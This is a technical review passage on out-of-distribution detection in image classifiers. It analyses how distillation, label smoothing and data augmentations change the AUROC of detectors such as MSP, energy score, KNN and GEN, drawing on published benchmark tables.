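The next experiment started from better teachers. Lee and Cheon fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with outlier exposure and distilled them into students that saw only ID images. The students again detected OOD images about as well as their teachers. The following AUROCs are for a teacher that had seen Tiny ImageNet as OOD data:

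| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | LSUN (scenes) | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (WRN-40-2) | 84.28 | 95.16 | 94.19 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Student (WRN-40-2) | 90.95 | 96.03 | 94.50 | 99.94 | 99.78 |
| Student (DenseNet) | 93.30 | 96.61 | 94.19 | 99.94 | 99.83 |

The DenseNet student has a different architecture and half as many parameters, but it detects OOD images just as well. The teacher's probabilities for ID images must therefore contain information that helps the student detect OOD images it has never seen. Distillation also recovered the accuracy lost through outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 76.63% to 75.58%, and the student reached 76.80%.

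*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) found something similar when the teacher was an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement helps to reveal unfamiliar inputs. It trained a single student network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions, and the student generally detected OOD inputs about as well as the ensemble. Some versions of the student were also trained with auxiliary data, so they didn't learn only from the ensemble's predictions on ID images.

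Both results suggest that a student inherits its teacher's ability to detect OOD images. If so, distillation should help most when the teacher is a better detector than the student would be if trained alone.

### Distillation without soft labels

The example of the two huskies doesn't directly apply to DeiT, a family of vision transformers that Touvron and colleagues introduced in 2021. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, which gathers information from the patches and feeds the final classifier. The distilled version of DeiT adds a distillation token with its own classifier.

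The class token's classifier learns from the ordinary labels and the distillation token's classifier learns from a convolutional teacher. The loss gives them equal weight:

L = ½ H(y, p_class) + ½ H(y_teacher, p_dist)

H is cross-entropy, and y_teacher is a one-hot label for the teacher's top class. If the teacher gives husky a probability of 0.95 for one photograph and 0.70 for another, y_teacher is "husky" for both. At test time, the network combines the outputs of the two classifiers.

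Hard labels can have some of the same effect as soft ones. The teacher labels each randomly cropped and altered version of an image separately, so the label may change between versions. If it labels three quarters of the versions of an ambiguous photograph husky and the rest wolf, and the student can't predict which label a version will get, the student minimises its loss by assigning a probability of 0.75 to husky and 0.25 to wolf. A clear photograph would get the same label every time.

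DeiT's distillation may also help because its labels are less soft. DeiT's training recipe uses label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which soften the labels for the class token. The teacher's labels remain one-hot, even for a blend of two photographs, so half of the loss keeps falling as the logit gap grows, without a finite limit. If soft labels harm detection in the undistilled DeiT, adding these hard labels could undo part of the harm. Comparing OOD detection with the class-token and distillation-token classifiers separately would help test this.

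### Matched pairs of pretrained classifiers

The strongest evidence that distillation itself makes a difference comes from Galil and colleagues, who paired models from their 525 pretrained classifiers so that the two models in each pair differed only in the method under study. They used MSP as the score and averaged the relative improvement in AUROC at each of their eleven difficulty levels.

Distillation produced the largest improvement at most difficulty levels above 3. At levels 0 to 3, where the OOD images are easier to detect, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more. Adversarial training made little difference. Galil and colleagues plot the improvements but don't give their size in the text, so the result is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how much distillation improves detection.

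The comparison with pretraining is complicated because the OOD test classes also come from ImageNet-21k, so a pretrained network may have learned to recognise some of the classes it is supposed to flag as unfamiliar. The ranking at the easier levels also seems sensitive to the choice of models. An earlier version of the work, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), compared 484 classifiers and found distillation to be the most helpful method at every level.

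That earlier version also gives some idea of which networks the pairs contain. It lists 55 distilled networks in six architecture families:

| Family | Distilled networks | Undistilled networks |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 28 | 28 |
| CaiT | 10 | None listed |
| LeViT | 5 | None listed |
| DeiT | 4 | 4 |
| PiT | 4 | 4 |
| ResMLP | 4 | 5 |

Each pair must include an undistilled network, so these families could provide at most 40 pairs, 28 of them from XCiT. The true number is probably lower, because the distilled XCiT networks take images of several sizes and the undistilled ones apparently take only one size. Other pairs may come from families that the table doesn't list. But if most of the pairs come from XCiT, a type of vision transformer, the average is much weaker evidence about convolutional networks.

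This list also weakens the explanation based on soft labels. Several of these families use DeiT's distillation method, in which the teacher supplies hard labels. Much of the improvement that Galil and colleagues found may therefore come from networks trained without the teacher's probabilities.

#### Students that are better than their teachers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in the companion study *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ImageNet classifiers on a different task, separating a classifier's correct predictions from its errors on ID images. They again used matched pairs, and also measured calibration. Distillation almost always improved AUROC on this task, with the largest median improvement of all the methods compared. It also improved calibration the most.

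They defined distillation broadly, to include DeiT's method, a form of ImageNet-21k pretraining that uses a teacher, and a pruning method that removes parts of a network and trains what remains with the original network as the teacher. Students often improved even when the teacher was much worse than they were at both calibration and separating errors from correct predictions. The pruned networks also outperformed the original networks that taught them. Galil and colleagues had earlier tested networks pruned without distillation and found no improvement, so pruning alone is an unlikely cause.

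These results are hard to explain if students only inherit their teachers' abilities. But they don't directly contradict Lee and Cheon, who measured a different task, because a network can be good at one task and poor at the other.

The choice of teacher may also account for some of the difference. In the 2022 version, learning from a different model tended to improve both calibration and the separation of errors, whereas learning from the original version of the same model seemed to improve only one. Lee and Cheon's first students learned from teachers with the same architecture and training data, so there was probably less to gain.

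Distillation may also help large XCiT networks more than small ones. Among undistilled XCiT networks, larger ones tended to be worse at separating correct predictions from errors, with a Spearman correlation of −0.79 between the number of parameters and AUROC. The correlation was 0.35 among distilled ones. An average over all sizes would not show this difference.

### Results with MSP and KNN

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used several detectors to compare distilled and ordinary versions of five networks: ResNet-50, two sizes of ResMLP and two sizes of DeiT. MSP worked better on the distilled versions, but the other detectors gave inconsistent results. For example, KNN improved by 26.95 points on the distilled ResNet-50 but got worse by 8.96 points on the distilled DeiT-B.

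These points aren't AUROC. Zhu and colleagues use a detection error rate called DER99, for which lower is better. They set the threshold so that 99% of the training images that the network classifies correctly score above it. They then count two kinds of error on each test set:

- The detector rejects an image that the network classifies correctly.
- The detector accepts an image that the network gets wrong, either because it is OOD or because the network has misclassified it.

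DER99 is the number of errors divided by the number of test images. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 ImageNet test images correctly, and the detector rejects 2 of those 80 and accepts 15 of the other 20. That makes 17 errors, so the DER99 is 17%. If the detector accepts 30 of 100 OOD images, the DER99 is 30%, since the network's prediction is wrong for every OOD image.

Zhu and colleagues average DER99 over eight test sets, only four of which contain OOD images. The other four contain ImageNet classes in ordinary photographs, corrupted images, and renditions such as paintings and cartoons. This gives an advantage to MSP, which is good at finding misclassified images, and to more accurate networks. If accuracy in the example rises from 80% to 84% and the detector still accepts three quarters of the misclassified images, DER99 falls from 17% to about 14%, although the detector is no better.

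Higher accuracy could explain part of the improvement with MSP, but not most of the 27 points that KNN gains on ResNet-50. The distilled ResNet-50 that Zhu and colleagues describe was produced with a method called MEAL V2 and is just over 80% accurate, compared with about 76% for the ordinary one. A four-point gain in accuracy on each of the four test sets with ImageNet classes would lower the eight-set average by at most about two points.

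KNN also had much room to improve. On the ordinary ResNet-50, its average DER99 was 69.22%, compared with 31.59% for MSP. KNN accepted more than 99% of the OOD images from iNaturalist and the scene datasets Places and SUN. Subtracting the 26.95-point improvement leaves about 42%, still worse than MSP without distillation.

The same detector looks much better by AUROC, which was 80.64 in Xiong and colleagues' test of torchvision's v1 ResNet-50. The DER99 threshold depends on the lowest-scoring 1% of correctly classified training images, so a change in those few scores could shift DER99 a lot without changing AUROC much. ResNet-50's large improvement at this one threshold therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking improved as much.

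The ResNet-50 and DeiT-B results also come from different kinds of distillation. MEAL V2 trains the student to match the probabilities of an ensemble of larger networks, while DeiT uses hard labels from a single convolutional teacher. Because the architectures differ too, we can't tell from these results which difference matters. A distilled DeiT also has two final feature vectors, one for the class token and one for the distillation token, and a KNN detector could use either or a combination.

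### Other differences between students and undistilled networks

Even in a perfectly matched pair, distillation adds a second network, so the effect may come from the teacher's training data or architecture as well as from the form of the labels. A teacher trained on more images or more classes may give the student information that the student's own training set doesn't contain. Lee and Cheon's experiment with outlier exposure shows that this can happen even when the student trains only on ID images. For ImageNet classifiers, a teacher pretrained on ImageNet-21k could pass on information about the OOD test classes.

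A convolutional teacher may also change the features that a vision transformer learns. In DeiT, this could happen with either hard or soft labels. To separate the effect of the teacher's architecture from that of its labels, researchers would need to train students with several teachers, using both kinds of label for each.

Distilled students are often more accurate, which improves detection with MSP. Across the 56 ResNet-50s discussed earlier, AUROC rose by an estimated 0.23 points for each point of accuracy. At that rate, a student that is two points more accurate would gain about half a point of AUROC. Galil and colleagues matched the architecture and the recipe but not the accuracy, so the improvements they report include this effect.

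The student and the ordinary network can also differ in training time. Matching rules this out where the records are complete, but comparisons of public weights can include a student that trained longer. Galil and colleagues leave the cause as a question for future research.

One way to test the explanation based on soft labels is to change how the teacher is trained. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that distillation works much less well when the teacher was trained with label smoothing. Smoothing pulls the teacher's representations of images in the same class into tight clusters, which removes information about how each image resembles other classes. In the husky example, such a teacher would give the clear and ambiguous photographs nearly the same probabilities, so its labels would be little better than smoothed ones.

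Müller and colleagues measured the student's accuracy, but their result suggests a prediction for OOD detection. If distillation helps because its labels are image-specific, students of a smoothed teacher should be worse detectors than students of an unsmoothed one, even if the smoothed teacher is more accurate. If they weren't worse, the teacher's data or architecture would become a more likely explanation. A fair test would use soft labels, keep everything else the same, and report both MSP and KNN.

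When a student is trained with mixup, its teacher may have to label blended images, even if it never saw any in its own training. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) measures how this affects calibration, robustness, and the information that passes from teacher to student. It cites earlier work by Choi and colleagues, who found that such images make the teacher's labels less useful. The same problem could affect OOD detection, since a teacher that is unreliable on blended images may label them with unwarranted confidence. A controlled comparison would need to include students whose teachers label only clean images.

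## Augmentations that change the image but not the label

Image-only augmentation leaves the correct class with a target probability of 1, so unlike label smoothing, it doesn't limit the gap between the correct logit and the others. Any effect on detection probably comes from changing which properties of an image the network responds to. Published effects range from a gain of more than eight AUROC points to a loss of more than 13, depending on the augmentation, the detector and the test images.

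### What the network learns to ignore

RandAugment and TrivialAugment apply random operations to the picture, while random erasing stops the network from relying on any single region. Other methods alter the picture in different ways:

- AutoAugment uses operations like RandAugment's, in combinations that an automated search selected because they improved accuracy.
- AugMix distorts an image in several ways and blends the results with the original, which keeps the picture fairly natural.
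- PixMix mixes the image with an auxiliary picture. *ARES* (2025), a paper on synthesising outliers, gives fractals as an example.
- Style augmentation repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, often a painting. This replaces the textures but keeps the shapes.
- DeepAugment passes the image through an image-to-image network whose weights it has deliberately distorted.

AugMix and PixMix blend pictures as mixup does, but they never bring in a second class, so the label can stay as it was.

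Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps detection by weakening spurious features, which correlate with a label without being part of its meaning. Fine, high-frequency patterns are one example. If a network relies on such a pattern to recognise a class, an OOD image containing the pattern can produce a high score. Augmentation varies the pattern while the label stays the same, so the network must rely on something else.

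Augmentation can also teach a classifier to ignore information that would help it detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier is trained on leopards and horses, but not on sofas or zebras. If it relies on texture, it may classify a leopard-print sofa as a leopard, and style augmentation should make that mistake less likely. But a zebra is shaped roughly like a horse, and its stripes are the best sign that it isn't one. A network that has learned to ignore surface patterns may confidently classify it as a horse. Similarly, a network trained to be fully confident about distorted images of dogs may also be confident about other odd-looking images.

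### The benefit that OpenOOD v1.5 reports

Zhang and colleagues tested five image-only augmentations in OpenOOD v1.5, along with RegMixup, which also mixes labels. For ImageNet-200 they trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs and averaged three runs. For full ImageNet they used ResNet-50, with the original developers' weights where possible. They scored both sets of networks with MSP and ASH, and the ImageNet networks also with ReAct. The table shows the change from ordinary training, in points:

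| Dataset | Augmentation | MSP, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | ASH, near-OOD | ASH, far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | Style augmentation | −2.35 | −1.69 | −1.73 | −0.20 | −2.96 |
| ImageNet-200 | RandAugment | −0.17 | +0.21 | −0.82 | +0.63 | +0.21 |
| ImageNet-200 | AugMix | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.49 | +0.76 | +0.64 |
| ImageNet-200 | DeepAugment | −1.95 | −1.34 | −1.77 | −0.06 | −1.37 |
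| ImageNet-200 | PixMix | −1.19 | +0.10 | −1.02 | +1.11 | −0.58 |
| ImageNet | Style augmentation | −0.24 | +0.50 | +0.04 | −0.84 | −1.50 |
| ImageNet | RandAugment | +0.58 | +0.04 | +1.64 | −0.73 | +0.72 |
| ImageNet | AugMix | +1.47 | +1.44 | +3.99 | +0.31 | +1.45 |
| ImageNet | DeepAugment | +0.65 | +1.03 | +0.97 | −1.84 | +0.59 |
| ImageNet | PixMix | +0.84 | +0.40 | +0.75 | −3.57 | +1.26 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that data augmentations help OOD detection, and that they help more when the detector is powerful. Their main example is AugMix on ImageNet, which adds 1.47 points to MSP's near-OOD AUROC and 3.99 to ASH's. ASH with AugMix reached 82.16, the best near-OOD score of any method in their benchmark.

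Of the five augmentations, only AugMix improves every score, and the general conclusion is too broad for the other four. On ImageNet-200, none of those four improves near-OOD detection with either ASH or ReAct. On ImageNet, most of them improve it, but all four make far-OOD detection worse with both detectors. PixMix lowers ASH's far-OOD AUROC from 95.74 to 92.17, which nearly doubles the share of image pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order, from 4.3% to 7.8%.

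The gains are mostly on near-OOD images for ImageNet and on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, which is odd because the two datasets share the same five OOD collections. The networks differ in size, number of classes and training schedule, any of which could explain the difference. Style augmentation, DeepAugment and PixMix all made the ResNet-18 less accurate, and they also lowered its near-OOD AUROC the most. Part of the explanation may be that a small network can't learn both the classes and the distortions in 100 epochs.

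AugMix's large gain on ImageNet may not come entirely from the altered images. Krumpl and colleagues list an AugMix network with the same accuracy as the one that showed this gain, 77.63%, and report that it trained for 180 epochs, twice as long as torchvision's v1. If both groups used the same weights, as seems likely, the gain could partly reflect the longer training. The AugMix paper also proposed a loss term that rewards similar outputs for different versions of an image. On ImageNet-200, where the training length was the same, AugMix gained less than a point on every score.

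#### When the known images are also distorted

Confidence about odd-looking images helps when the images belong to known classes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which keeps the OOD images but adds three kinds of unusual ID images: corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), renditions such as drawings (ImageNet-R) and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2). Detectors tend to flag these ID images as OOD, and most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet drops by more than 10 points.

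Augmentation recovers part of the loss. All five image-only augmentations raise near-OOD AUROC with MSP and with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. AugMix raises it from 60.79 to 63.14 with MSP and from 61.21 to 69.66 with SHE. Four of the five also help with GradNorm, which computes its score from gradients.

Far-OOD detection benefits much less. SHE's far-OOD AUROC barely changes with AugMix and falls with the other four, while GradNorm's falls with all five, most with PixMix, by 13.5 points. Zhang and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. A network that is less sensitive to distortion in familiar objects may also be less sensitive to images that contain no familiar object.

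### Random erasing and TrivialAugment on three datasets

Xiong and colleagues included random erasing and TrivialAugment in the ablation that measured label smoothing and mixup. These networks differ from the baseline in one ingredient only. The table again shows changes in points:

| Training data | Added to the v1 recipe | MLS, near-OOD | MLS, far-OOD | KNN, near-OOD | KNN, far-OOD | Accuracy |
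|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | Random erasing | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −1.18 | +0.17 |
| ImageNet-200 | TrivialAugment | −0.47 | +0.04 | −0.53 | −1.06 | +0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random erasing | +0.95 | +0.89 | +0.66 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | TrivialAugment | +4.63 | +4.18 | +1.68 | +2.30 | +0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random erasing | −0.09 | +2.64 | −0.27 | +1.47 | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | TrivialAugment | +0.87 | +3.24 | −0.20 | +3.13 | +1.53 |

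Xiong and colleagues say that on ImageNet-200, image-only augmentations have a relatively small impact on both logits and features. This is clearly right for MLS, where no change reaches half a point, but less clear for the features. Random erasing and TrivialAugment each lower KNN's mean AUROC by about 0.8 points, more than label smoothing (0.3) or plain mixup (0.4) but less than CutMix (1.4). Most of the drop is on far-OOD images, where it is about five times the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues report between baseline runs. NNGuide, which combines features with logits, loses 1.4 points with random erasing and 1.2 with TrivialAugment.

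The summary doesn't hold for CIFAR-10, where TrivialAugment raises MLS's near-OOD AUROC from 87.52 to 92.15 and lowers its FPR@95 from 61% to 32%. The AUROC gain is about ten times the standard deviation between baseline runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Random erasing's gain of 0.95 is only about twice that standard deviation and could be partly noise.

Greater accuracy can't explain the CIFAR-10 result either. TrivialAugment improves accuracy by 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.67 on ImageNet-200, yet only the CIFAR-10 network becomes a much better detector. The small size of CIFAR-10's training set is a more plausible explanation, but at most a partial one. With only 50,000 training images, the network may overfit and so gain more from varied images. However, CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images, and TrivialAugment adds less than a point to MLS's near-OOD AUROC there.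 Its gains on CIFAR-100 are mostly on far-OOD images, with both MLS and KNN. Nobody has published an experiment that varies training-set size separately.

MLS also had more room to improve on CIFAR-10 than KNN did. On near-OOD images, it was 3.1 points behind KNN with the plain v1 recipe but almost level with TrivialAugment, where MLS scored 92.15 and KNN 92.32.

MLS loses that gain in a full modern recipe. When Xiong and colleagues combined all the augmentations on CIFAR-10, including label smoothing and mixing, MLS's near-OOD AUROC fell to 85.88, below the baseline. KNN's rose to 92.82, slightly above its score with TrivialAugment alone. Engineers using MLS would therefore do better to add TrivialAugment to the simple recipe without the soft labels that often accompany it.

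### Seventeen augmented ResNet-50s

Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ResNet-50s cover the widest range of augmentations. Of the 22 networks in their augmentation group, five were also trained on mixed labels (mixup, CutMix, RegMixup, NoisyMix and a "texture/shape debiased" network). The other 17 are listed here against the baseline. AUROC is the mean over 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC | Difference from baseline |
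|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19 | 89.07 | |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.63 | 89.72 | +0.65 |
| AutoAugment, 270 epochs | 77.52 | 89.54 | +0.47 |
| Texture-biased | 75.31 | 89.03 | −0.04 |
| OpticsAugment | 74.25 | 88.88 | −0.19 |
| RandAugment, 270 epochs | 77.65 | 88.78 | −0.29 |
| Fast AutoAugment, 270 epochs | 77.69 | 88.77 | −0.30 |
| PRIME | 76.99 | 88.63 | −0.44 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 76.74 | 88.62 | −0.45 |
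| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.89 | 88.56 | −0.51 |
| Style augmentation | 74.68 | 88.35 | −0.72 |
| Stylized and ordinary images, then ordinary only | 74.68 | 88.34 | −0.73 |
| Shape-biased | 76.31 | 88.26 | −0.81 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 | −1.00 |
| DeepAugment | 76.76 | 88.03 | −1.04 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 87.29 | −1.78 |
| Stylized images only | 60.22 | 84.65 | −4.42 |
| Diffusion-like noise | 67.26 | 84.24 | −4.83 |

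Only AugMix and AutoAugment beat the baseline, by 0.65 and 0.47 points. Most of the others are within a point of it. The two networks that fall far below it also classify ordinary photographs badly. The two style-trained networks with an accuracy of 74.68% have almost identical results throughout, so they may be the same weights listed twice.

For each network, Krumpl and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 10 points across detectors and test sets. AugMix's gain is about a fifteenth of that, so the choice of detector and the type of OOD image matter far more than AugMix.

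The standard deviation, however, measures how much scores vary across the 168 combinations of detector and test set, not how uncertain the gain is. Every network is tested on the same combinations, so even if AugMix gained exactly 0.65 points on each one, the standard deviation would still be about 10. Judging the gain would require the difference for each combination, and several training runs per augmentation to show how much the result varies by chance. Krumpl and colleagues publish only averages, for one set of weights per network.

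Training length is another uncertainty. Both networks that beat the baseline trained for at least 180 epochs, but so did RandAugment and Fast AutoAugment, which scored slightly below it. The table includes PixMix at two training lengths, and doubling its training from 90 to 180 epochs raised accuracy by 0.75 points and lowered mean AUROC by 0.78. Xiong and colleagues found that doubling the training of the plain v1 recipe on ImageNet-200 changed MLS by at most 0.1 points, so longer training alone probably explains little of the gain from AugMix.

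These averages look less favourable than Zhang and colleagues' results. The two groups' accuracies for AugMix, PixMix, DeepAugment and style augmentation agree to within 0.01 points, so they seem to have tested some of the same weights. Much of the difference may come from the choice of test images. Zhang and colleagues' clearest gains on ImageNet were on near-OOD images, and only two of Krumpl and colleagues' eight test sets are near-OOD.

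#### Does less reliance on texture help?

Krumpl and colleagues' results don't support the idea that texture is the main source of false confidence, because the shape-biased network was not a better detector than the texture-biased one. Its mean AUROC was 88.26, compared with 89.03, although its accuracy was a point higher. One pair of networks can't settle the matter, and the 0.77-point difference may be chance, but mixing stylized images with ordinary ones didn't improve on the baseline either.

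The networks also show little sign of overconfidence on ID images. Fifteen of the 17 have a lower calibration error than the baseline's 3.62%, whereas the mixup network's is 20.40%. They may still be overconfident on OOD images, which calibration error doesn't measure.

### Augmentations that resemble the test images

An augmentation can introduce images similar to those in an OOD test set. For example, PixMix adds fractals and similar structures to training images, and Textures, one of the three far-OOD collections for ImageNet, consists of surface patterns. A network trained with PixMix has seen many intricate patterns, so its score on Textures partly reflects how it learned to treat them.

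Training with PixMix could raise or lower the score of a picture that contains only a pattern. The fractal in a PixMix image is unrelated to the label, so the network may learn to ignore patterns and give such a picture a low score. But the network also learns to give "dog" full probability when a fractal covers much of the dog. It may then treat intricate patterns as a normal part of ID images and place pure patterns closer to them, which would raise the score.

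Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with both effects. With ASH, PixMix raises far-OOD AUROC by 1.11 points on ImageNet-200 but lowers it by 3.57 on ImageNet, although both averages include Textures. Textures is one of three collections, so its AUROC would have to fall by nearly 11 points to cause the ImageNet drop alone. The paper reports only the group averages, and the scores for each collection are in an online spreadsheet. Averages with and without Textures would show how much of the change comes from that collection.

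There may be a similar overlap in Krumpl and colleagues' tests, because their synthetic images imitate problems such as sensor failure, which noise-based augmentations may resemble. In the full-spectrum test, the overlap is with the ID test images, since style augmentation produces training images that look like some of the renditions in ImageNet-R. TrivialAugment's large gain on CIFAR-10 is harder to attribute to overlap, because the gain is just as large on near-OOD images, which are ordinary photographs of objects.

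When a method trains directly on OOD images, OpenOOD v1.5 guards against this problem by requiring that those images share no categories with the OOD test images. The rule doesn't cover the fractals and paintings that an augmentation mixes into its training images, because they have no such categories.

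## Why the same recipe helps one detector and harms another

On a ResNet-50 with torchvision's v1 weights, the energy score detects OOD images slightly better than KNN. With the v2 weights it is far worse, as the AUROCs that Xiong and colleagues report show:

| Detector | v1 weights | v2 weights | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 82.68 | 52.88 | 29.80 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 0.73 |

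Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor (the recipe) depends on another (the detector). Without an interaction, both detectors would lose the same number of points. Here the energy score loses 29.07 points more than the other detector, enough to reverse their ranking. It leads by 2 points with v1 and trails by 27 with v2.

A recipe can also improve one detector while harming another, as mixup and CutMix do on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the full v2 recipe raises KNN's mean AUROC from 91.8 to 95.0, but it lowers MLS's mean AUROC from 89.3 to 89.1 and raises MLS's near-OOD FPR@95 from 61% to 72%.

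### How much of the variation comes from the pairing

An analysis of variance measures how much each factor and each interaction contributes to the differences in a set of results. For the four AUROCs above, the average is 74.03, and each result is the sum of four parts:

AUROC = average ± recipe effect ± detector effect ± interaction

The recipe effect is 7.63, the detector effect is 6.25 and the interaction is 7.27. The energy score with v1, for example, is 74.03 + 7.63 − 6.25 + 7.27 = 82.68. Each effect's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of the three squares, which gives 39% for the recipe, 26% for the detector and 35% for the interaction.

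Krumpl and colleagues applied the same method to their 56 ResNet-50s and 21 detectors. They added the category of OOD image (near, far, extreme or synthetic) as a third factor. The extreme images were handwritten digits and clothing.

| Source of variation | Share of variance in AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
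| Pairing of detector and OOD category | 5.30 |
| Pairing of network and OOD category | 3.39 |
| All three together | 8.66 |
| Residual | 10.62 |

The pairing of network and detector accounts for more variance than the network and the detector do separately (16.77% combined). A detector's average performance across many networks is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on any one of them.

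Some of the pairing's 21.05% share is random variation. The pairing has 1,100 free values, and if each picked up as much noise as the residual suggests, noise alone would produce a share of about 2.5%, leaving about 18.6% for the pairing. The three-way term has 3,300 free values, so noise could produce about 7.5 of its 8.66 points. That would leave only about 1.2 points for a term that Krumpl and colleagues call non-trivial.

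When they left out the near-OOD images, the pairing's share rose to 33.4% (33.9% in their supplement's table). They suggest that near-OOD images hide the interaction because all detectors do poorly on them. But most of the increase occurs because the shares must add up to 100%. Near-OOD images are much harder than the rest, so removing them shrinks the OOD category's share from 34% to about 7%, which alone would raise the pairing's share to about 30%. Only the remaining three or four percentage points suggest a stronger interaction.

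The shares also depend on which networks and detectors the analysis includes. If GEN, another detector that uses the network's outputs, replaces the energy score in the two-by-two example, the interaction's share drops from 35% to less than 0.1%, even though the recipes are the same. This happens because GEN loses almost exactly as much as KNN, scoring 83.31 with v1 and 82.46 with v2. Similarly, a collection with more modern recipes, or fewer detectors that use the energy score, would give a figure other than 21%.

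Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50s, so they couldn't compare the recipe's influence with the architecture's. Because they had only one set of weights per recipe, the share attributed to the network also includes chance differences between training runs. The residual reflects variation between test sets in the same category, such as SSB-hard and NINCO, rather than between training runs.

### What each formula does with v2 weights

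The formulas explain much of the interaction. In this table, p_j is the probability of class j, v_j is its logit and f is the feature vector:

| Detector | Score, high for ID | v1 | v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | −‖f − f_(k)‖ | 80.64 | 79.91 | −0.73 |
| GEN | −Σ p_j^γ (1 − p_j)^γ, over the M largest probabilities | 83.31 | 82.46 | −0.85 |
| MSP | max_j p_j | 80.62 | 77.00 | −3.62 |
| MLS | max_j v_j | 83.02 | 72.84 | −10.18 |
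| NNGuide | Energy × guidance from similar training images | 86.68 | 65.77 | −20.91 |
| ViM | Energy − α‖r‖ | 82.38 | 57.01 | −25.37 |
| Energy | log Σ_j exp(v_j) | 82.68 | 52.88 | −29.80 |
| ASH | Energy after modifying f | 83.97 | 53.53 | −30.44 |

The four detectors that lose more than 20 points all use the energy score. Soft labels reduce the gaps between logits, but this doesn't explain why the energy score loses three times as much as MLS. The difference between the two scores does:

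energy = MLS − log MSP

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term adds to the score, and it adds more when the network is less confident. OOD images tend to have low confidence, so this term raises their scores relative to those of ID images. With v1 weights, the term is usually much smaller than the differences in MLS. With v2 weights, the differences in MLS are smaller and the term is larger.

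This can reverse the order of two images, as in a hypothetical example with 1,000 classes where GEN uses γ = 0.1 and M = 100.

| Recipe and image | Largest logit | Each other logit | MSP | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels, ID | 16 | 0 | 0.9999 | 16.00 | −20.4 |
| One-hot labels, OOD | 10 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 10.07 | −38.8 |
| Soft labels, ID | 6.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 7.42 | −48.0 |
| Soft labels, OOD | 5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 7.49 | −50.0 |

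With soft labels, the energy score ranks the OOD image above the ID image, although MLS, MSP and GEN all rank them correctly. The mistake comes from the 999 small logits, which are each only half a point higher for the OOD image but together contribute more to the sum than the largest logit does. v2's calibration error implies an average confidence of about 40%, as in the third row.

If this explanation is right, the energy score should lose less AUROC when the wrong classes contribute less to the sum. Two other results from Xiong and colleagues fit this prediction. On ImageNet-200, which has only 199 wrong classes, label smoothing lowers AUROC by 4.5 points for the energy score and 3.0 for MLS, a much smaller difference. On ImageNet, timm's A1 weights give AUROCs of 81.81 for the energy score and 82.43 for MLS, although A1 uses the same label smoothing, mixup and CutMix settings as v2.

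A1's loss function may be the reason. Binary cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.1 pushes each wrong logit towards about −9.2. Together, the 999 wrong classes then add only about 0.1 to the energy score's sum of exponentials, while a correct class at its target adds about 9, so the energy score is nearly the same as MLS. A1 and v2 also differ in their optimizer and other settings, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

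#### Detectors that build on the energy score

ViM (virtual-logit matching) subtracts a penalty from the energy score. The penalty is the length of r, the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary, multiplied by a factor α that matches it to the typical size of the logits. This adds information that the logits may lack, but ViM is only about 4 points above the plain energy score on v2.

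ASH sets the smaller activations to zero and adjusts the rest before computing the energy score. It is 1.3 points better than plain energy on v1 and 0.7 points better on v2, so most of its 30-point loss seems to come from the energy score rather than its changes to the features.

NNGuide uses the energy score twice, once for the test image and again for the nearest training images. On ResNet-50 v2, its AUROC falls between those of the energy score and KNN, as one might expect since it combines the two. With label smoothing on ImageNet-200, however, NNGuide drops from 87.83 to 71.48, below both the energy score at 82.15 and KNN at about 86.3. On RegNet, another convolutional architecture, the v2 recipe lowers NNGuide's AUROC from 87.09 to 42.82, which is worse than chance, but lowers the energy score's only from 82.94 to 68.70. If an OOD image resembles training images that the network classifies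 with low confidence, the energy scores of both may be too high for the same reason, and multiplying them would compound the error.

#### Detectors that hold up

GEN is an entropy-like score that falls as the network spreads its probability over more classes. Uncertainty about an OOD image therefore lowers its GEN score, whereas it raises its energy score. GEN also uses only probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit of an image doesn't change its score. When v2 weights replace v1, GEN loses 0.9 points on RegNet and 1.6 on MobileNetV2, while the energy score loses 14.2 and 10.0.

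MSP also has both properties but loses more than GEN on ResNet-50. MSP uses only the largest probability, while GEN also uses how the remaining probability is distributed, which may help when soft labels limit the largest probability for ID images. KNN loses little, which shows that v2's features still separate ID from OOD images about as well as v1's.

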